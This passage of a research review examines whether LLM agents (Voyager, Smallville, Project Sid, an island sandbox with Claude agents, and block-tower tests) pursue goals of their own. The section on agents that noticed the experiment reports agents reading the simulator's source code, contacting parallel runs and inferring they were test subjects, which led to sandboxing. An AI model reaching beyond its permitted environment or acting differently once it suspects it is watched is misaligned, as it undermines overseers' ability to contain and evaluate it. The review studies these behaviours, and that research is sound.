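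GPT-4 does adapt within a task. If the agent is seven iron ingots short of a chestplate, the scaffold passes that information to GPT-4, which rewrites the program. Goal-directed behaviour requires this kind of change in approach, although the task itself came from a prompted curriculum.

A separate call to GPT-4 then checks the agent's state to see whether the task succeeded, for example by treating rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie. If it did, the scaffold stores the program in a skill library with a short description. For each later task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best. The library also helps in new worlds. Starting in one with an empty inventory, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts and needed 36 rounds.

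### The random curriculum

Voyager collected an average of 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, over three runs. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals, averaged 19. ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions, never got more than four. AutoGPT and ReAct were both told to explore the world and get as many items as possible, so the instruction alone does not produce much exploration.

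Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Voyager. The last column of the table gives approximate item counts, calculated from the average of 63.

| Version of Voyager | Reported effect | Items found |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | – | 63 |
| Random curriculum | 93 per cent fewer items | about 4 |
| No self-check | 73 per cent fewer items | about 17 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | full system finds 5.7 times as many | about 11 |

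For the random curriculum, Wang and colleagues listed 101 items that Voyager had obtained and drew each next task from the list at random. GPT-4 still wrote the programs, and the library and the checker stayed in place. Every task was therefore possible, but an agent with no items might have to make a diamond sword first. In this sense, Voyager's exploration comes from its curriculum. The other parts can carry out a task, but without a sensible choice of the next one they get about as far as ReAct.

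A random draw, though, ignores the order of prerequisites and the agent's surroundings as well as novelty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the preference for new things contributed. A fairer baseline would draw at random from the tasks that the agent could complete with what it was carrying. Wang and colleagues did try a sensible fixed order, a list of ten steps from chopping three logs to mining one diamond, and it also fell short of the automatic curriculum. That is not very surprising, since the list led to a single item and the measure was the number of different items.

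A bigger gap concerns the source of the curriculum's good order. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum draws on this "internet-scale knowledge". Its mistakes also suggest recall, since it sometimes proposed a copper sword, which the game did not contain. Exploring the game could not have revealed this item, but it is a natural guess for a model trained on text about iron and golden swords. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a study of multi-modal information in similar systems, describes the curriculum prompt as focused on collecting resources from wood to diamond. This is the game's standard progression, which a player could also learn from a guide.

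None of the ablations removes GPT-4's prior knowledge of Minecraft. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write programs, they still used GPT-4 to choose tasks. A world with altered rules would be a better test, because the usual order of tasks would then mislead the agent. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that researchers must separate what an agent already knew from what it learned during the run. Voyager's rising item count mixes the two. Its skill library grows through interaction with the world, but the sequence of tasks may owe much more to GPT-4's training.

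### A party in Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wanted to create characters whose behaviour people would find believable. They put 25 of them, all running on GPT-3.5, in a small simulated town called Smallville. Each character started with a paragraph about their job, habits and relationships, which the scaffold split into separate memories.

From then on the scaffold added everything the character observed to a long list. Since the list soon outgrew the context window, the scaffold gave each memory a score and put only the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

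$$\text{score}=\text{recency}+\text{importance}+\text{relevance}$$

The scaffold rescales each term to between 0 and 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is $0.995^{24}$, or about 0.89, before rescaling. For importance, the model rates each memory from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

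Under this formula, an intention that the model rates as important starts with a high score, and each retrieval resets its recency. It will therefore tend to return to the prompt repeatedly, so part of what looks like determination in a replay may come from the way memories are scored.

Two more components, reflection and planning, work on the same list. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model then writes questions about the agent's latest memories and draws general conclusions, for example that a student called Klaus is dedicated to his research. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1, so the model also outlines the day, then divides the outline into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

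The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave a café owner, Isabella, the intention of holding it from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and wrote in her friend Maria's description that Maria had a crush on Klaus. Over two game days, Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. The number of characters who knew about the party rose from one to 13 out of 25. Park and colleagues established this by interviewing every character and finding the conversation in which each one had heard the news. Five of the twelve invited characters came.

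The researchers supplied the party, its time and place, and the romance, and the agents sent invitations, decorated and attended without anyone having coded these steps. In a traditional game, a designer would have had to script each character separately. It is harder to tell whether the model recalled the steps from its training text, which would have included many descriptions of parties with invitations and decorations. A party with an invented custom, such as a rule that guests must never hear the location from the host, would have better tested whether the agents could work out what a particular goal required.

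Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments; one of them, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said in interviews that they were interested in the party, but they had made no plan to go.

Some goals also came from other characters. Isabella's neighbours proposed adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she rarely refused. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that this agreeableness comes from the training that makes models follow instructions. Users could give a character a goal more directly by writing to it as its "inner voice". One user told the pharmacist John in this way that he would stand against Sam for mayor. John decided to run and told his wife and son, which would look like his own ambition to someone watching a replay.

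For the main evaluation, 100 people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked answers to interview questions by how believable they were. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method for rating players of competitive games. The full architecture scored 29.89. The rating fell to 26.88 without reflection and to 25.64 without reflection or planning. The version with no access to stored memories scored 21.21, which was not significantly different from the 22.95 for paid crowd workers who wrote answers in character.

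Each component therefore makes the answers more believable, but this doesn't show that it helps an agent to pursue a goal. An answer could rank first by giving a fluent reason that the model had just made up. The ablation also applied only to the interviews. Park and colleagues ran the town once with the full architecture and then limited what each version could retrieve when it answered, because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. We therefore don't know from this experiment whether anyone would have come to the party if the agents had lived through those two days without planning or reflection. Park and colleagues don't overstate their case. They compare their agents to animated Disney characters and say in a footnote that the behaviour does not imply "genuine agency".

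### Roles, taxes and a religion

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera ran groups of up to about a thousand agents in Minecraft. They reported that the agents developed specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. In their scaffold, about ten modules for functions such as memory, goals and speech run at the same time. One central module makes the decisions, so that an agent's actions match what it says, for example when it promises someone a pickaxe.

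Project Sid first tested agents alone, with the instruction to explore and gather items. The agents averaged 17 different items in half an hour, but some found fewer than five and the best found 30 to 40, mainly because some started in rich forests and others in caves. Differences in starting location can therefore look like differences in character or ambition.

The table separates the supplied content from what followed in the group experiments.

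| Claim | What the researchers supplied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The same traits and community goal for 30 agents, memories of a farm, a pasture, a forest and a mine, and a prompt to choose a subgoal in view of what others were doing | The agents took up different, fairly lasting occupations |
| Rules | A 20 per cent tax, signals to pay it, three campaigners, an election manager and a timetable for voting | Agents paid about 20 per cent, voted with the campaigners and then paid the new rate |
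| Religion | The doctrine and 20 priests with a strong wish to spread it | Other agents, including some in other towns, began to use its vocabulary |

The most substantial result concerns roles. Thirty agents with the same instructions took on different roles, such as farmer, miner, guard and engineer. When Ahn and colleagues removed the module that lets agents form impressions of one another, the agents' roles became alike and kept changing. The division of labour therefore depended on information about other agents that no prompt could have contained in advance. The agents' shared traits may also have helped them specialise, since these traits described each agent as preferring to work alone and telling others what it is doing.

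The prompts at least partly determined which kinds of role appeared. A village whose inhabitants all remember a farm and a mine is likely to have farmers and miners. When Ahn and colleagues changed the community goal to a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, while an artistic village had curators and collectors.

The roles are also labels that GPT-4o assigned afterwards, based on the subgoals each agent had generated. The agents saw the same subgoals when they decided what to do, so the finding that farmers collected seeds and artists picked flowers shows only that agents acted on their announced subgoals, not that they had formed professions. That is still useful to know, because four guests in Smallville didn't act on theirs. Ahn and colleagues note that some agents' subgoals fitted more than one role.

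In the tax experiment, three campaigners argued for or against taxation among 25 voters, and the agents received an amended constitution halfway through a 20-minute run. In one run with campaigners against the tax, the rate fell from 20 per cent to between 5 and 10, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. In a good control, the researchers froze the constitution, and payments stayed constant although the campaigners kept arguing. The campaigners therefore changed payments by influencing the votes that amended the constitution. An agent that follows whatever instructions it receives would behave the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents understood the rule as a law or cared about the community chest. The agents also didn't invent any of the institutions.

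The evidence for the religion is the weakest. It comes from a single run with 500 agents, in which 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion with a Flying Spaghetti Monster, started out in one town. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had only said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Even an agent that said it was tired of hearing about the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total could never fall, and its steady rise over two hours is weak evidence of belief. The Smallville interviews were stricter, because Park and colleagues confirmed that each agent knew about the party and traced how it had found out. A lasting change in what agents did would be better evidence of conversion, for example if agents that had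 not started out as priests travelled to another town to preach.

The same run produced topics that nobody had planted. Agents in one town talked a lot about ecology, while pranks were popular in another. These topics are closer to something the agents added themselves, but a language model had generated the agents' personalities at random. With about 33 agents starting in each town, a few keen environmentalists in one place might be enough to explain the difference. Repeating the run with the same personalities shuffled between the towns would show whether this was the cause.

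Ahn and colleagues acknowledge two limits on their main claims. Their agents lack strong innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community. The models also learned from existing human knowledge, so the simulations cannot show how institutions such as democracy would arise from nothing.

### What an ablation can credit

All three projects relied on ablations, but the results can't be read as each component's share of the credit because the losses can overlap. In Voyager, replacing the curriculum reduced the number of items obtained by 93 per cent and removing the self-check reduced it by 73 per cent, which adds up to 166 per cent. Most items need both a feasible task and a correct judgement of when to move on, so an agent that lacks either one misses them.

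To divide the credit between the two components, we would also need a run with neither. Suppose that run found 3 items (an invented figure). Adding the curriculum first would raise the count from 3 to 17, a gain of 14, and adding it last would raise the count from 4 to 63, a gain of 59. The average gain is 36.5. The self-check would add 1 item if added first and 46 if added last, an average of 23.5. The two averages add up to 60, the difference between the full system and the run with neither component. A component's average gain over all orders is called its Shapley value. By this measure, the curriculum gets about 61 per cent of the credit, well below 93 per cent.

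Even a perfect division of this kind would leave the origin of the goal open. Let $Y(c,g)$ be the number of items an agent finds, where $c$ is 1 if a component is present and 0 if it isn't, and $g$ does the same for the instruction to explore. An ablation measures

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)$$

which for Voyager's curriculum is roughly 63 minus 4. Finding out whether the exploration depended on the instruction requires a different comparison, $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$, and that needs a run in which nobody has told the agent to explore. Voyager's rivals had such an instruction as well. In Project Sid, the agents without a social module kept their community goal, and in Smallville, the party was already among the events that the ablated versions had to answer questions about.

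The missing run, Voyager without the instruction to explore, is hard to define because that instruction is largely the same text as the curriculum, the component credited with the exploration. If we delete only the prompt's opening sentence about discovering diverse things, the rules still require novel tasks, and the required answer format still ends with the next task. If we delete those too, there is no curriculum left.

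The instruction to explore is easier to remove when the scaffold doesn't depend on it. Cloos and colleagues came close to removing it when they ran five agents on their island without the file describing a curious character and with a shortened system prompt. If an agent still explores under such conditions, it didn't need the deleted text to do so, although other sources of the goal remain.

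## Agents given no task

Cloos and colleagues built a virtual island with no score, mission or final level. They left coding assistants on it for thirty hours at a time, observed their behaviour, and then tested what the assistants had learned. Other researchers who have left agents without a task have mostly only observed them.

### Thirty hours on the island

The island has platforms of different heights, including a tall column named the Spire. Its loose objects are twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Cloos and colleagues also included a hidden effect for the agents to find, in which new cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough.

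In the main experiment, thirteen agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone in its own copy of the island, and each run began with the single word "Begin". Every hour, the scaffold cleared the conversation and put every object back in its place. The agent kept only a folder of text files: one for events, one for knowledge and techniques, and any notes or programs it had added. Five minutes before each reset, the scaffold prompted the agent to update its memory.

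The hourly resets were added because agents without them became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. A thirty-hour run is therefore thirty short runs connected by notes, and some of the sustained activity visible in a replay is due to the scaffold.

The agents did a lot, and their activities varied. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four stacked ten or more cubes in a single column. Agent 9 used the ring as a basketball hoop and threw the rock at ten cubes arranged like bowling pins. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, Agent 12 laid out a different figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Some agents also rested, which meant answering the automatic message with a single full stop and doing nothing in the world.

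Cloos and colleagues watched the replays and drew up a fixed list of activities. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided every hourly transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and labelled each one. In a separate pass, it read the agents' final memory files and marked which activities they had recorded. The agents were the same model as the labeller, which read their descriptions as well as their movements. Some labels therefore rely on the agents' own accounts. For example, twelve cubes on a plain count as a constellation mainly because the agent said it was making one. The evidence for physical feats is stronger, since the replays show the eight agents that recorded climbing the Spire standing on it.

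Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour counts as play. They look for unnecessary rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals held lightly and pursued for their own sake. A language model acting as judge found 682 episodes with at least one of these features in 23 thirty-hour runs. Its instructions let it report no episodes and excluded talk without bodily action.

One episode is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the sense used here. In its twenty-second hour, agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, and the program reported ten perfect cycles. The agent recorded this as a triumph and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty cycles, which the program reported as complete after 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this didn't fit with the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing each cube again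 before it could fly. The agent withdrew its record and added a pause between cycles. The pause was too short, so the agent lengthened it and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

Nothing on the island rewarded juggling, but the agent still changed its method when it found that the outcome hadn't occurred. A fixed routine for producing success stories would have stopped at the monument. However, Cloos and colleagues picked this episode for close study, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. Developers also train coding assistants on programming work, where a test that finishes suspiciously fast is a familiar warning sign. The agent may have applied a habit of checking from that training to a goal of its own.

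### Experienced agents against fresh ones

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents one hour on a fresh island with an assigned goal. They gave the same goals to thirteen agents that had only the blank memory templates. Both groups used the same model weights, so any difference had to come from the memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of experience | Agents with none |
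|---|---|---|
| Build as many towers of five cubes as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar scores, and every agent built higher than 4 |

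Twelve cubes make only two towers of five, so an agent that built a third must have made new cubes with the rock. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 4 per cent chance of a gap as wide as eight against two if experience made no difference. The evidence on this goal is therefore moderately strong.

One of the two fresh agents that built more than two towers found the trick during its hour. It had finished two towers and declared the goal met when it noticed a new cube near the rock. It threw the rock again to see whether more would appear, and ended with five towers. Thirty hours of experience therefore made an agent more likely to know the trick, but a capable agent could also discover it within an hour.

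These tests are evidence against one version of the claim that the agents only replayed their training. The notes contained facts about the island that the agents could only have learned there, because the island did not exist when the model was trained. One of these facts was that a mid-jump throw was possible, which the designers of the simulator hadn't known.

Cloos and colleagues assigned all four goals, so the scores measure what the agents knew and could do, but provide little evidence of why they explored during the thirty hours. An agent whose scaffold made it take random feasible actions around the island and record the results might have produced equally useful notes. A comparison group of such agents would show how much the agents' own choice of activities added, as the random curriculum did more roughly for Voyager.

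### Editing the memory

Cloos and colleagues then chose three experienced agents, erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's memory files, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

Agent 2 lost the rock trick. It went from building six towers on average to two, the most that the original cubes allow, while its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. Agent 1 lost the mid-jump throw, and its time to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

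Agent 7's notes contained a false claim that the command for placing cubes couldn't stack them reliably, along with advice to throw them instead. Once the agent no longer had this advice, it built taller towers.

Twelve comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce 0.6 false positives on average by chance. The effects appeared on the goals where each piece of knowledge should matter, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The edits therefore show that particular sentences in a file caused particular abilities and failures. They also closely resemble the memory-reset test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for curiosity. Each edit involved one selected agent, so the experiment can't show how often agents depend this much on their notes.

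The false beliefs affect goals as well as skills. On their replay page, Cloos and colleagues write that one agent developed a sophisticated taste for ground patterns, and agent 12 spent most of its run on such patterns. But agent 12 had also recorded as a verified fact that jumping gave almost no lift, and it advised its future self that climbing was a dead end. It never reached a platform in its thirty hours or in the later tests, although other agents regularly climbed by jumping. Its apparent preference for ground patterns may therefore be partly the result of a bad measurement.

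Its long series of drawings can be explained in a similar way. At the start of a session, agent 12 reviewed the list of figures it had already made and chose one that was missing. A program could do the same with a list of shapes. To find out whether the agent had a lasting preference for drawing, an experimenter could erase the list and the false note about jumping, and leave the agent alone again. Cloos and colleagues report edits to the notes only for runs with assigned goals, so we know that the notes affected how well agents performed, but not how much they determined what agents chose to do.

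### The direction that remained

Cloos and colleagues describe their instructions as minimal, with no mention of a specific task, reward or activity. They did not ask for towers, drawings or basketball in any prompt. But the agents received a lot of other text, and according to a figure caption, the researchers asked the agent "to be curious and to explore".

| What the agent received | Behaviour it could help to explain | Still there in the runs without a persona? |
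|---|---|---|
| Persona file: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." | Exploring and changing activity | No |
| System prompt: the name Eko and the description "a being living in your world" | Spelling its name in cubes, building memorials | No |
| Automatic messages asking it to continue | Staying active | Yes |
| Memory templates for events, techniques and hypotheses | Running experiments and writing up results | Yes |
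| Names such as Spire and Peak | Climbing | Yes |
| Commands for picking up, placing and throwing | Stacking and ball games | Yes |

The full system prompt also warned the agent against wasting time in a loop with the automatic message. The warning and the message together made doing nothing a mild breach of instructions, though agents still rested at times.

The memory templates may have influenced the agent's behaviour more than is usually assumed. The knowledge template included suggestions to mark some entries as hypotheses, note whether the evidence was weak, moderate or strong, and write down what would confirm or refute them. These suggestions outline an experiment, and the agent read them at the start of every hour, so they may be part of the reason it ran controlled tests.

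The platforms' names might matter too, though nobody has tested this. Agent 9's notes mention platforms called SteppingStone, TowerBase and Summit, and the route it worked out for the Spire crossed them in a sensible order. The agent had to discover the jumps itself, but the names suggested that there was somewhere to go.

### Without the persona, and with other models

Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without the persona file, also on Claude Opus 4.7. Their shortened system prompt gave only the workspace's location, the fact that it persists, and how to fetch the world's instructions. The agents kept their memory files and all other settings. After thirty hours, the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

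If the sentences about curiosity and boredom had been the main cause of the variety, removing them should have narrowed it. This comparison is the best evidence from the island that the behaviour didn't simply follow from a character description, but it is small. If half of all agents normally take up some activity, a group of five will have one or none doing it 19 per cent of the time by chance, so a real drop would be hard to tell from chance.

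The measure is also coarse. The labeller recorded whether an agent's notes mentioned an activity, so an agent that bowled once in thirty hours would get the same mark as one that bowled all day. The persona might have affected how long agents spent on each activity without changing which activities the labeller recorded.

Removing one cause won't change an agent's behaviour if another is enough to produce it, so a stronger ablation would also replace the memory templates with an empty file and the names with neutral labels. The automatic message is harder to remove, because without it the run would end the first time the agent stopped. The scaffold could instead send "You may continue or end the session", and the experimenter could measure how long each agent continues.

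The comparison with other companies' models supports the same conclusion as the ablation. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full prompt and the persona but did far less than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded a pattern on the ground, and one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. In the judge's catalogue of play, the thirteen Claude agents averaged 38 episodes per run, the Kimi agents 22 and the GPT-5.5 agents 15.

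Claude agents were about as varied without the persona as with it, while agents on two other models had the persona and were much less varied. The model is therefore the most likely source of the difference. However, each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant (Claude Code, Codex or Kimi Code), which has its own standing instructions and tools, so changing the model also changed much of the scaffold.

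Cloos and colleagues also ran two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, in Claude Code for ten hours each. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each of the four signs of play, with Sonnet in between. All three models used the same scaffold, so it can't explain the gap. But the gap doesn't show that Opus is more inclined to play, because the scores reflect both ability and inclination. An agent that keeps failing to stack two cubes won't get as far as inventing variations on a tower. The judge was also another Claude model, which may find Opus's style of narration easy to recognise as play.

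If the model is the source of the behaviour, the cause lies in its weights, and hence in its training. We don't know what kind of training produced it. Anthropic might have rewarded enthusiasm and initiative, or the larger model might have absorbed more stories about castaways and children at play. The agent could still be recalling which activities to choose, even when it has to work out for itself how to carry them out on an unfamiliar island.

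### Agents that noticed the experiment

In early trials, the agents could see the rest of the computer they were running on. Some read the world's source code, or found parallel runs and began to interact with them. Others inferred from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and started writing notes about what the researchers were testing. Cloos and colleagues then confined each agent to a sandbox, where it could access only its workspace and the island.

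The sandbox no longer had the telltale folders, but the full system prompt still mentioned sessions, an automated message and the address of a web server. A model that could recognise an experiment from folder names might also recognise one from these details, even if it wrote no notes about doing so.

This means training could also shape behaviour in another way. If a model treats its situation as a study of what a free machine does, it may continue the text the way it would expect an account of such a study to go, with curiosity, humour and a few touching memorials. Some behaviour does seem meant for an audience. For example, Agent 10 announced its juggling monument in the world's chat, although it was alone on the island. Habit explains this equally well, since coding assistants normally report finished work to a user. An experimenter could tell half of the agents that someone will watch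 the recording and the other half that nobody will, then compare what they build.

This worry applies less to the tests of skill. An agent may describe itself as curious because it suspects that researchers want to hear it, but it can't get ten objects onto the Spire by guessing what researchers want.

### When agents mostly sit and read

*Read and Ignore* (2026) reports on language-model agents in open-ended conditions, where agents on ten models had access to records in public-service scenarios but no explicit task. The agents were idle in 80.3 per cent of these runs. In 18.7 per cent, they produced a document or other artefact, or chose a task for themselves.

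The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of open-ended runs, so they did not lack information. Across the whole study, agents used 27.3 per cent of their turns to reread files. With an explicit task, agents produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs but read the records in only half of them, which means that many summarised records they had not read.

The setting seems to strongly affect what agents do when given no task. Agents stated that they needed an instruction in 32.4 per cent of the open-ended scenario runs, compared with 1.2 per cent in a sandbox without any scenario context. An office full of case files suggests that the agent is an employee who should wait for instructions, while an island with a ring and a rock does not. Neither setting includes a task, but the model can infer from its surroundings what kind of situation it is in. Claims about what agents do "when left alone"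 therefore need to specify the setting.

Inactivity can also come from a prompt. *OpenLife* (2026) describes long-running agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. OpenClaw's default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and told it to stay silent when idle. The agents started few activities of their own, and the developers later removed these instructions. Low activity under such a prompt is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies, as is high activity under a prompt that praises curiosity.

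A third influence is the previous assignment. AI Digest (2025) runs the AI Village, a group of agents that share a chat and usually receive a common goal. In October 2025, the organisers announced a week without a common goal. They encouraged each agent to choose its own and suggested that they not all pick the same one. The agents chose projects ranging from generative art to news digests, though the organisers had asked for at least some of that variety.

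In earlier breaks, the agents had looser instructions and tended to continue old tasks. According to AI Digest's timeline, they spent a two-day holiday in July 2025 trying to fix the T-shirt sizes in their online shops, after a competition to sell merchandise. In August, after a week of playing computer games, they had a week to do whatever they liked, and Claude Opus 4 used it to reach a new best in the puzzle game 2048. A language model wrote the timeline's summaries, which may contain errors, so they are better used as illustrations than as data. Still, they suggest that an agent with persistent memory may carry on with its last goal when nobody supplies a new one. An observer who joins at that point will think the agent chose the project itself.

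### The same project every time

Szeider gave his agents fewer tools than any of the other studies did. They had only a searchable memory and a channel to a human operator, so everything they made was text. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent produced projects, in four it experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature.

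The projects could be elaborate. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 started with the way ants mark good routes with scent, and proposed adding a negative scent to mark bad ones. It developed the idea into an algorithm, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 each kept to one pattern in all three runs. If every run had drawn its pattern at random from the overall mix, three or more of the six models would be that consistent only about 3 per cent of the time, so the models do seem to differ. But Szeider set the randomness of their output very low, which makes repeated runs of a model more alike than in ordinary use. Low randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had the lowest setting of all and still showed a different pattern each time.

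The operator's replies also gave some agents some direction, although Szeider allowed replies only when an agent wrote first. In one run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. The agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic. In a run on Opus, the operator questioned a link the agent had drawn to Gödel's theorems in logic, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead.

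*AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, an informal report by the software engineer changkun, describes agents that repeated themselves when given no task. The engineer gave a single agent a clean computer and told it to decide for itself what to do. After finishing a project, the agent started again from what it had left behind, and this continued for 42 rounds. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. The themes stayed the same when the engineer wiped everything and started over several times, although Claude switched between programming languages.

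Files carried over from one round to the next easily explain repetition within a run, but not across fresh machines, where no files survived. changkun concludes that the theme came from training, and that with so little in the context the model produces its most probable idea. That is plausible, but Claude and Codex also have different standing instructions, so the weights may not be the only cause. The report also doesn't give the number of restarts. changkun suggests that Claude's choice might reflect a preference for self-sustaining systems, but admits that the evidence falls far short of proof. The choice could also be explained by the Game of Life being a common programming exercise.

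The thirteen agents on the island diverged from the same start, but they could still have drawn on a shared set of ideas from training. Their divergence needn't mean that each had interests of its own. How different they seem depends partly on the level of description. "Builds, climbs and makes patterns" would fit most of the Claude agents on the island, just as "writes a small program" fits every one of changkun's runs. Chance also had more influence on the island, because an early success or a mistaken note went into memory and could affect every hour that followed. Agent 12's belief about jumping shows how large the effect of one such accident can be.

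Nachkov and colleagues' scaffold reminds the agent to generate a task, so it can show which goal the agent picks but not whether the agent would set itself a goal at all. This is the main difference in design from the island, where no step in the loop calls for a task. Their agent's choices were also easy to steer. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the next ones changed accordingly, but the agent didn't save the request to memory and the effect soon wore off, which makes this a clear case of prompted behaviour.

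changkun tried a subtler form of steering, with a guideline that mentioned no goal. Claude should spend roughly 80 per cent of its effort on consolidating existing work and 20 per cent on exploring. Without the guideline, it kept adding shallow features to its life simulator. With it, the agent went deeper into the mathematics of such systems and began to explore versions in continuous space. The theme stayed the same under both conditions, while the apparent depth of interest depended on one line of text. changkun describes only one run of each version, so the contrast might be luck, and repeating it a dozen times would be a cheap way to find out.

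## Whether agents use what they can do and what they find

The smaller Claude models on the island played less than Opus 4.7, perhaps because they were less able to play or less inclined to. Scores on assigned tasks are ambiguous in the same way. An agent told to build the tallest tower it can may build a short one because it measures the blocks badly or because it stops too soon. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

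In several experiments, researchers deal with this problem by first measuring what an agent can do, or recording what it has seen, and then observing how much of that it uses in a larger task. If the agent doesn't use an ability it has shown, the reason can't be that it lacks the ability.

### Towers from blocks of unknown height

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities and resources for the goal in its prompt. This covers only part of the definition used so far, which also asks whether behaviour changes with the outcome or the route. Their score compares what the agent achieves with what its abilities would allow:

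$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{A-B}{C-B}$$

$A$ is the agent's average result on the task, $B$ is the average result of a policy that acts at random, and $C$ is the best average result that any policy with the agent's measured ability could reach. A score of 1 means the agent uses its ability in full, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the agent's ability.

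In the simplest of the four tasks, the agent gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, but the agent doesn't know their exact heights. It can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The prompt explains this and mentions that repeated readings help.

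Repeated readings help a good deal. Four such blocks are on average 9, 8, 7 and 6 cm tall, so the hard part is usually telling the second from the third. An agent that reads blocks of 8 and 7 cm once each will get their order wrong about 17 per cent of the time. With four readings of each, the figure falls to 3 per cent.

To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate the height of one block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. Each simulation added errors from this record to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest, and summed their true heights. The average sum shows how tall the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it does when measuring is the only task.

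In an invented example with four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the best two make 17 cm. Models A and B both build towers that average 16.2 cm. A measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, but B measures poorly and could reach only 16.2 cm. A therefore scores $(16.2-15)/(16.8-15)$, or about 0.67, and B scores 1, because only A left some of its ability unused. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum-entropy score does not adjust for ability in this way.

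Some researchers deliberately make no allowance for an agent's capability. In the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) count competence as part of goal-directedness, because an agent that can't achieve a harmful goal poses less danger. In their simulated business, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo kept exceeding its budget. Counting competence is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it can't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was making full use of the abilities it had.

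### What the tower experiments found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. They seemed to fall a little short on tasks that involved measuring, but the shortfall was within the margin of error. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task.

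In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but then built poorly matched towers without taking them. In another run, with four blocks, the same model measured the two that looked tallest four times each and built the best possible tower, at 19.07 cm. It had measured the other two blocks only once, so luck may have contributed to this success. Either run alone would be a poor guide to how the model usually behaves.

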